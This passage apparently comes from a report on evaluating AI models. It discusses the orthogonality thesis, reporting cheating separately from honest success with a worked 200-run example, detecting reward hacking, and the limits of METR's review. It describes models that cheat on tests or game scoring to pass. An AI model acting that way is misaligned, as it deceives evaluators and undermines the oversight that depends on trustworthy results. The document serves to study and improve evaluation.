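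A single highly capable agent with terrible final goals would be stronger evidence for the orthogonality thesis than a correlation between capability and alignment could be against it. Current models that cheat or give malicious advice show that skill does not guarantee good conduct, but they are not quite examples of such an agent. Cheating on a test may be a habit or a way to get a reward, and need not reveal a final goal. The examples evaluators have found therefore support the thesis without proving it in Bostrom's form.

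Evidence against the orthogonality thesis would have to come from attempts to build the missing combinations of intelligence and goals. Suppose several teams tried hard to train capable systems with many different goals, and whichever method they used, the system became bad at planning whenever its goal was cruel or trivial enough. That would be some reason to think that minds cannot combine such goals with good planning, but it would not be proof, because an untried method might work.

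Correlations matter more for predictions. If capable models have usually been well aligned, and a developer trains the next one in much the same way, it is reasonable to expect the pattern to continue. That expectation weakens if the developer changes its methods, spends less on safety training or gives the model more freedom to act. Its strength also depends on what the alignment scores measured. Helpful answers on Chatbot Arena are a poor basis for predicting what a model will do when it could gain something by breaking the rules.

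### What an evaluator should report

NIST, the US standards agency, says a test's scoring has to capture what the evaluator intended and withstand attempts to game it. When models keep finding new loopholes, evaluators can't be sure their scoring does this, but they can publish enough detail for readers to see how much a result depends on the scoring.

The most useful step is to report each kind of outcome separately. Suppose a model has 200 runs, with these results:

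| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Solved honestly | 90 |
| Passed by cheating | 40 |
| Tried to cheat and failed | 10 |
| Tried honestly and failed | 50 |
| Declined the task | 10 |

The model passed the tests honestly in 45% of its runs (90 of 200), which is how often a company that wants honest work would get it. It passed 65% of the tests either honestly or by cheating (130 of 200), and tried to cheat in 25% of its runs (50 of 200). It succeeded in 64% of its honest attempts (90 of 140). Readers given only one of these figures could not work out the others.

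Evaluators should also say how they looked for cheating and how much they are likely to have missed. AISI used a language model to search its records, checked it against examples people had found, and describes its rates as lower bounds. Its staff also read the records behind its published capability results to make sure cheating has not inflated them. Reports should include the exact instructions given to the model, because Kouremetis found that a few sentences could cut the rate of cheating by about three quarters. If a model solves more tasks honestly once the instructions discourage cheating, it was probably cheating on some tasks it could have solved honestly.

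A capability score should come with its range of tasks and its margin of error. METR (2026) warned in January that time horizons differ enormously between fields. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR also saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, because the measurements are too imprecise. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities had also become harder to measure.

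OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, because METR had seen confidential information. METR disclosed this and said that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. It added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so people should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
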